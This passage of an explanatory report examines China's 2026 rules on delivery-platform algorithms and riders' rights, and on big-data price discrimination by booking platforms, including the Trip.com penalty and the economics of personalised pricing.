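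The official guideline on rest and pay, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, defines working time more broadly, adding an allowance for waiting, preparation and physical needs. Companies should negotiate this allowance with unions or workers' representatives, along with the longest day and the longest unbroken stretch of work, after which the app must stop sending orders for a while. If Meituan's limit included such an allowance, some riders would have to stop well before their twelfth hour of deliveries.

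Platforms are also trying two ways of extending delivery deadlines to allow for red lights. Meituan adds the average wait at the junctions on the route. In the second method, which began in parts of Suzhou in late July 2026, the app measures the rider's actual wait and adds that to the deadline. Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD have promised to try this in parts of Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026).

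The difference matters for safety because a rider who runs a red light keeps the extra time if the app adds an average wait to his deadline, but gains nothing against the deadline if it adds only the time he actually waited. He still has a reason to hurry, since a faster trip leaves time for another order. Meituan also pays riders for waiting at lights. In 2025 it made nearly 1.28 million of these awards, totaling 70 million yuan, or about 55 yuan each.

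One of the platforms' promises under the negative list is to ignore a rider's past record of accepting orders. This could change a lot, because *Renwu* found that part-time riders who refused too many orders then had fewer to choose from.

The promises also rule out using age and gender to assign orders, but not punctuality. If older riders are slower on average, an algorithm that favours punctual riders will send them less work without using their age. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare how many orders riders of different ages receive, not just check the algorithm's inputs.

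### Algorithm negotiation

In March 2026 the national trade union federation, the labour ministry and two business associations issued trial guidelines for algorithm negotiation, in which unions and platforms discuss the rules of the work and sign an agreement. 法治日报's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026) lists five core topics:

- how the platform allocates orders
- income and the platform's commission
- working hours and rest
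- time estimates and route planning
- assessment, rewards and penalties

Eighteen large platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, road freight and parcel delivery had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers by 10 November. The freight platform Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9%. The ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 wrote the local hourly minimum wage into their agreements, and T3 promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. The parcel company SF promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect income, according to 赵.

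These are real gains if the companies keep to them. But the published highlights do not include a longer delivery deadline, although time estimates were one of the five topics. In August, the union had announced that it expected 18 agreements covering 25 million people. It met that target, which shows that it can get companies to sign, but checking what happens to a rider's pay is much harder.

The talks may not represent riders well. The guidelines require at least five workers' representatives, while the agreements cover an average of about 1.4 million workers per platform. The platform's own union picks the representatives under the guidance of higher unions and gives preference to stable, long-serving workers, so riders who quit because they cannot meet the deadlines are unlikely to take part.

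Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University whom Lu and Chen interviewed, is more hopeful. He argues that industry-wide unions can reach scattered workers and bargain harder than single-company unions. The federation held 68 meetings to collect complaints before the talks. Industry-wide talks also suit platforms that will not change until their competitors do.

### The October 2026 draft measures

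The labour ministry's draft measures would turn much of the earlier guidance into a binding regulation. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The draft adopts 算法取中 as a principle. Article 28 would also bar companies from using clearly abnormal data, or data from rule-breaking, to set general performance targets, according to Liu Man's report *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (2026). This directly targets the feedback that *Renwu* described. But its effect would depend on whether companies correct the affected delivery times or just delete them, as the example of the nine riders shows.

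Article 29 would require a person to review the facts before a company bans an account, stops a worker's orders or demands a large sum in compensation. In an emergency that affects public safety, the algorithm could act first, and a person would check the decision promptly afterwards. Fu Xiaoling, in *外卖员、主播等权益新规* (2026), adds that a person would have to answer workers' objections within 48 hours. The Henan rider's 50-yuan fine is probably too small to need review in advance, but he could demand an answer from a person.

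The draft would guarantee "appropriate" rest after four hours of continuous work but does not specify how long. Pay for normal work could not fall below the local minimum wage, and the calculation would have to account for what workers spend on their own equipment, as 郭 explains. This matters for riders because someone paid slightly more than the minimum may earn less than it after paying for his own scooter and battery.

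The penalties look weaker than the duties. According to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026), companies that break the rules would be liable under existing law. For instance, a company that paid less than the minimum wage would have to make up the difference. If that were the only penalty, a company that expected few complaints could underpay workers and lose little if caught.

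Li Gan and Dong Baohua argue in *构建和谐劳动关系的再反思* (2026) that imposed labour rules are neither the only answer nor the best one, and that the state should concentrate on competition law and on support for people who move between jobs. They have a point about choice, since a forced log-off takes income from riders who want to work a long day, and some will resent it. But the rules are most useful when the few large platforms set similar deadlines, because riders can then hardly escape a bad deadline by changing platforms.

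### Injuries, and workers outside the agreements

Protection after an accident has improved more clearly than deadlines have. *Renwu* described riders whose stations had never insured them, and one who couldn't make a claim because his account vanished while he was in hospital. A newer public scheme covers any injury that happens while a worker is carrying out a platform order, and workers pay nothing. Xinhua reports that the scheme went nationwide in July 2026 and had 34.59 million people enrolled by the end of that month.

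There is still little independent evidence on how often riders get hurt. *新业态从业者职业伤害保险的模式选择与制度建构* (Liang Dong, 2026) cites a finding that more than 30% of platform workers have been injured at work at some point. That figure includes drivers and couriers, and it does not show whether the rate is rising or falling. The injury scheme could supply the denominator that the police counts lack. It ties each claim to an order, so its administrators should be able to publish injuries per million orders before and after a city starts adding time for red lights.

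Figures on income and hours are also weak. One part-time Meituan rider told *Renwu* that he earned about 10,000 yuan a month in Beijing before 2017, working about nine hours a day, and that after he moved to Chongqing he earned less than 7,000 in one month. No comparable independent figures show what riders earned before and after the fines ended.

The agreements also don't cover most platform workers. They reach 25 million people, less than a third of the 84 million who did such work in China in 2023. Wang Yubiao, a commentator at a Chinese business daily, notes in *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* (2026) that small platforms, franchised outlets and contractors' staff are still excluded.

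Caixin Global reported in 2020 that Meituan and Ele.me had stopped building their own workforces in 2017 and relied on labour companies to manage riders. A platform can abolish a fine in its app while one of these contractors keeps deducting the same money under another name. Xu Saiya warns of this gap between headquarters and local stations in *取消超时扣款折射治理温度* (2026). The union federation plans a second round of talks with branches and major contractors, starting in cities with many orders and workers.

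The draft measures would help some of these riders by making platforms responsible for contractors that lack proper qualifications, and by letting workers name both the platform and the contractor in a dispute. They would also bar companies from pushing riders to register as self-employed businesses. The measures would not cover people who really work independently, so a platform would still gain by persuading a court that its riders are independent.

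## When is it illegal to charge customers different prices?

Article 21 targets big-data price discrimination. According to Li Dan's *算法歧视消费者* (2021), a platform that does this collects data on each customer's purchases and spending power, decides which products to show them, and then sets a price close to the most they will pay.

Suppose Chen and Lin want the same hotel room for the same night, on the same cancellation terms, and search at the same moment. Chen books thirty nights a year through one app and never looks elsewhere. Lin compares that app with two others before she books. From their histories, the app's model estimates that Chen will pay up to 900 yuan and Lin up to 500, so the app shows Chen a price of 880 yuan and Lin 480.

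The app could also show both of them 880 yuan and give Lin a 400-yuan coupon. The result is the same but harder to catch, because screenshots of the listed price would match. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, expects platforms to shift to this method, according to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026).

Prices can also differ for reasons unrelated to the individual. If everybody pays 700 yuan on a busy Friday and 480 on a quiet Tuesday, the price depends on demand. A welcome coupon for every new account is closer to being illegal, since it favours newcomers over regulars like Chen, but the seller doesn't have to estimate what anyone will pay.

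Guo says that platforms mostly recommend products that suit what they think a customer will spend, rather than changing prices. Chen might see a 900-yuan suite first and Lin a 480-yuan room, although either could find the other's room at the same price. A ban on charging different prices for the same product would not stop this.

### What Article 21 and the older laws require

Article 21's ban on "unreasonably differentiated treatment" applies to all "trading conditions" (translation by Toner and colleagues), a term broad enough to include Lin's coupon. The ban doesn't cover the Friday price, because that price doesn't depend on anything about the customer. Nobody has to prove that the company dominates its market or deceived anyone, but the Provisions don't define "unreasonable".

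The most useful attempt at a definition came from Shanghai's market regulator, in trial guidance for the city's shopping platforms in November 2021. The guidance tells platforms not to use these facts about a customer when setting terms:

- how often they have viewed something
- their willingness or ability to pay
- how dependent they are on the platform
- how often they buy
- the brand of their phone or computer

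It also lists acceptable reasons for treating customers differently. A platform may follow normal trade practice in meeting customers' actual needs, run offers for new users for a reasonable period, or protect vulnerable groups. It may give random discounts if the rules are fair, which depends partly on whether each customer has an equal chance. It may also treat customers differently for any other reason it can justify. By this standard, the app could not use Chen's thirty bookings to raise his price, but it could give Lin a welcome coupon for her first month.

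Article 21 has no fine of its own, so a case must be brought under another law. Han Kun's *应对多层次的“大数据杀熟”规制体系* (2021) sets out five that might apply, each requiring different proof.

| Law | What someone has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision using personal data led to unreasonably different terms | "Unreasonable" is again undefined |
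| Anti-Monopoly Law | The company dominates a defined market and treated equal customers differently, without good reason and with harm to competition | Proving dominance takes a great deal of evidence |
| Anti-Unfair Competition Law | The conduct disrupted competition and harmed rivals or consumers | Fines were low, at most 3 million yuan in 2021 |
| Consumer Rights Protection Law | The company violated the customer's right to information, choice or fair dealing | Customers rarely see what others pay |
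| Price Law | A false or misleading price tricked the customer into buying | A personal price can be stated truthfully |

The privacy law comes closest to Article 21. It also gives customers the right to an option that ignores their personal characteristics, and it requires companies to assess the risks before using automated decisions. If a customer sues over harm from misuse of personal data, the company has to prove it was not at fault. The customer still has to show that the app treated her differently, which is usually the hard part. Han Kun notes that the law doesn't ban all pricing based on profiles, and that cheaper offers for new or inactive customers may be lawful.

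The right to switch off personalisation helps less than it seems to. If the app's standard price is 880 yuan and Lin's profile gets her a coupon, Lin would lose the coupon by switching personalisation off, and Chen would still pay 880 yuan after doing the same.

### The 2026 rules, and what consent does

Under Article 31 of China's measures on the rules that online platforms write for their merchants and customers, a platform may not use those rules to charge different prices for the same product, under equal trading conditions, without the consumer's knowledge. A platform that does so faces penalties under the consumer law, where fines can reach ten times the illegal gains. SAMR and the CAC announced the measures on 7 January 2026, and they took effect on 1 February. *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Liu Jian, an SAMR official, said before the announcement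 that platforms' complex business models make clear boundaries hard to draw.

The ban in Article 31 mentions only platform rules, which the measures define as service agreements and trading rules drawn up in advance for everyone. A pricing model that no customer ever sees may not count as one. However, Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* describes the ban as also covering data and algorithms.

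The Rules on Pricing Practices for Internet Platforms, in force since 10 April 2026, close that gap. SAMR and the CAC issued them with the state planning commission. As translated in PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*, Article 15 forbids platforms and merchants to use "data, algorithms, platform rules, and other means" to set different prices for the same thing based on information such as a customer's willingness to pay, ability to pay or spending habits. The ban again applies only when the transaction conditions are the same and the consumer doesn't know.

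Other price differences remain lawful if the company explains them. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China’s new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), a platform that charges different customers different prices must display the rules for doing so. A platform that varies prices by time or demand must explain which factors affect them and show any surcharge separately from the base price.

Whether a price difference is legal therefore depends largely on what counts as a transaction condition. If being a new customer is one, Lin's coupon is lawful as long as the app publishes the rule. If having booked thirty nights is one too, the app could charge Chen more under a published rule, and the ban would prohibit very little. The Shanghai guidance suggests that the new-customer condition is acceptable and the thirty-night condition isn't, but the guidance is local and only advisory.

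According to PPC Land, pricing based on behaviour needs the customer's knowledge and consent under the privacy law. The test in Article 15 is only whether the customer knows, so a company could argue that a clear notice is enough. A line in a privacy policy probably isn't, since Chen could agree to the use of his data without learning that he pays more. Even a clear notice doesn't by itself make the pricing legal, because Article 21 and the privacy law forbid unreasonable treatment whether or not the customer knows about it.

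Customers may also learn very little from disclosure. Cheng reports in *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules* that Cui Lili, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, warns that platforms could meet the requirement without revealing what really affects the price. A notice that "prices may vary with your activity" would be true but nearly useless. The rules also waive the penalty for minor violations that cause no harm and that the company corrects promptly. A platform might try to avoid a penalty by refunding the few customers who complain, but an overcharge built into its pricing model would be hard to call minor.

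The platforms' own pricing promises under the January negative list also apply only under identical transaction conditions, but they are stricter because the wording Xinhua reports has no exception for customers who know about the price difference. More than ten internet companies had already pledged in April 2021 not to use their data to overcharge regular customers, according to Han Kun.

### Does it happen?

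Many people in China believe that platforms use customers' profiles to charge them different prices. In a Beijing Consumers Association survey published in March 2019, more than half of respondents said they had experienced this. In March 2025, a digital economics team at Fudan University reported that over 60% of users of online travel platforms suspected it had happened to them. Both figures come second-hand from 听风译码 (2026), *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价*, a commentary that is strongly critical of the platforms and doesn't describe the samples or the questions. The figures are evidence of distrust, but they don't establish how common the practice is, because a customer who sees a price rise between two searches may blame her profile when the hotel was simply filling up.

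According to the commentary, a consumer complaints site has 160,303 complaints that mention Ctrip, Trip.com's Chinese booking platform. That total includes every kind of complaint, from lost bookings to slow refunds.

Tests with different accounts are better evidence, and some have found higher prices for regular customers. Li Dan cites press reports that Ctrip showed higher prices for the same room to accounts with a purchase history than to accounts without one. The Beijing association named Ctrip, Qunar, Didi and the ticketing app Taopiaopiao. Ctrip and Qunar denied the practice and said promotions explained the differences.

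It is hard for outsiders to show that a company charged someone more because of their account history. Prices can change between two searches a minute apart, coupons run out, and companies test prices on random groups of users. Suppose a tester runs 50 searches with an old account and a new one, and the old account gets the higher price in nine of them. If two new accounts with identical histories also get different prices in eight of 50 searches, the first result is weak evidence that the company charges old customers more. A good test includes that second comparison, runs the searches simultaneously, uses many pairs of accounts, and records the final price after coupons.

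Even with larger samples, it can be hard to tell why customers are charged different prices. In 2021, after more than 800 test rides in five cities, Fudan researchers reported that iPhone users got smaller ride-hailing discounts on average than other passengers. An app might treat an iPhone as a sign of wealth, or it might give smaller discounts to frequent riders, and iPhone owners may ride more.

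The clearest case of different prices for the same product comes from the United States, where Amazon varied the prices of 68 DVDs in September 2000. 听风译码 reports that one film cost new customers $22.74 and existing customers $26.24. Amazon apologised, refunded the difference and said the test had been random. A random test would also have charged some existing customers more, so we can't tell from one pair of prices whether Amazon was telling the truth.

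Regulators are in a much better position than outside testers to detect unfair price differences. Under the January measures, platforms must give regulators data and technical help, and the pricing rules require companies to keep records of prices and transactions. With those records, SAMR could check whether customers who booked the same room in the same minute paid different amounts, and which data the pricing model had used.

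### What the courts decided

The best-known Chinese case began in July 2020, when a high-tier Trip.com member surnamed Hu paid the platform nearly 2,900 yuan for a room at a Hilton. When she checked out of the hotel, her invoice showed a rate of just under 1,400 yuan. In 2021 a court in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, awarded her nearly 4,800 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, people often cite the ruling as the first in China to recognise big-data price discrimination.

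According to Han Kun, the court instead held that the company had improperly collected and used customer data, and that this amounted to consumer fraud, which carries triple damages. Most of the award was three times the overcharge of about 1,500 yuan. The company appealed.

Hu's main evidence compared what she paid with the hotel's own rate. It did not show that Trip.com had offered the room to another customer for less. If the platform charged everybody 2,900 yuan, it badly overcharged Hu but did not discriminate against her. The same is true of an example in 听风译码, in which a traveller found a room in Japan for 7,000 yuan on Ctrip and 4,000 at the front desk.

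Fraud is often the easier claim for a customer because she can prove it with her own receipt. SAMR's 2022 rules define price fraud as tricking someone into a purchase with false or misleading prices. A company that shows one customer a price of 880 yuan and charges him exactly that has a good defense against a fraud claim, even if another customer pays 480 for the same thing.

A Meituan customer tried to prove discrimination directly by comparing the delivery fees on two orders of the same food from the same restaurant to the same address. He lost on appeal because the court found that the orders had been placed at different times and accepted that Meituan adjusts its fees to the volume of orders. The case, as Li Dan describes it, suggests that the standard is demanding, because few customers can compare their order with one placed in the same minute from someone else's account.

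### The Trip.com penalty and the Beijing investigations

SAMR penalized Trip.com in July 2026 for terms it imposed on hotels, not for overcharging loyal customers, although many people connected the penalty with that practice. According to Slaughter and May's *A Costly Trip* (2026), the two abuses were making some hotels sell exclusively through Trip.com's platform and stopping others from offering lower prices on rival platforms. SAMR fined the company 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in gains, according to RTHK's *Trip.com fined 5.1b yuan for anti-monopoly violations* (2026).

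Some of the conduct lowered prices. Trip.com used software to monitor rival sites and cut hotels' prices in its own system without the hotels' consent, and the confiscated money was commission on those bookings. Trip.com argued that its terms benefited consumers. SAMR replied that short-term prices are not the only measure of consumer welfare and that weaker competition would eventually hurt customers. That is a reasonable argument about competition, but it is irrelevant to whether Chen paid more than Lin.

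The case shows that a regulator can examine pricing software when it chooses to. SAMR studied algorithmic code and more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, and found that Trip.com had held over half of the hotel-booking market since 2020. Dominance is the hardest part to prove in an antitrust case about consumer prices, and SAMR has now established it for Trip.com.

Three days after the penalty, Shanghai's consumer council said that Trip.com still had to stop overcharging regular customers. The council accused the platform of charging more to loyal customers and to people who urgently need to travel. It asked the company to rebuild its pricing algorithm, make prices more transparent and pay triple compensation up front. 听风译码 reads only one phrase in Trip.com's 19 corrective measures as touching on the issue, a promise of "algorithms for good".

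The September investigations in Beijing also seem to be mainly about merchants. In its notice, the regulator cites the unfair competition and e-commerce laws but does not say what it suspects the four travel platforms of doing. In a separate statement quoted in Global Times' *Beijing probes 4 online hotel, travel booking platforms in fair competition push* (2026), the regulator complained that high commissions, forced bundling, opaque data practices and low-price promotions hurt businesses. Opaque data practices could include personalised prices, but the regulator has not said so.

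Consumers' prices don't seem to be SAMR's next priority either. On 2 December, SAMR described its antitrust plans for the next five years, singling out lowest-price clauses, exclusive dealing and collusion through algorithms as platform practices of concern, according to 凤凰网财经's *市场监管总局盯上“全网最低价”，平台这些做法要被查了* (2026). SAMR is also revising the Price Law, but *7家平台被罚超35亿，市场监管总局上半年重拳整治“内卷式”竞争* (马, 2026) mentions only unfair practices such as selling below cost as the revision's target.

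### Could personal prices help customers?

Economists have a serious argument for allowing personal prices. Suppose each booking costs the hotel and the app 300 yuan, and the app must charge Chen and Lin the same price. At 880 yuan, only Chen books, and the profit is 580. At 480, both book, but the profit is only 360. The app therefore charges 880, and Lin doesn't get a room. With personal prices, Chen still pays 880, Lin gets a room for 480, and the profit rises to 760.

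The result changes if Chen will pay at most 600 yuan. The best single price is then 480, because two bookings at that price make a profit of 360 yuan, while one booking at 580 makes 280. Personal prices would raise Chen's bill by 100 yuan without bringing in any more guests. Whether customers gain from personal prices depends on how many of them a single price would shut out.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized pricing in an experiment at ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site whose customers are businesses. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), they estimated that personalized prices would earn 19% more profit than the best single price. Customers as a whole would be worse off, yet more than 60% of them would pay less. A ban would therefore protect a minority from large increases but deprive the majority of smaller discounts. Hotel guests may differ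 from companies looking for staff, so the percentages may not apply in China.

Willingness to pay rises with need as well as wealth, although defenders of personalized prices often assume that the people who pay more can afford it. A man booking a room near the hospital where his mother is dying will accept almost any price, and an app that detects his urgency will charge him more. Student discounts and cheap advance bookings can attract price-sensitive customers without exploiting him, and everybody can see the rules.

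Secret prices also waste customers' time. Sixth Tone describes users who clear their cookies, search on cheap phones or copy complaints about high fares to their clipboards, hoping an app will read them. Some use the same pink dinosaur avatar to confuse the platforms. Guo thinks such tricks have clear limits. People who have to resort to them before they trust a price may well buy less.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because most of the profit seems to come from the most intrusive data. In work on Netflix cited by 听风译码, the economist Benjamin Shiller estimated that basing prices on ordinary demographics would raise profit by only 0.3%, while adding browsing histories would raise it by 14.55%. A platform would give up a lot of profit if it stopped using browsing history to set prices, so regulators have good reason to check its records.
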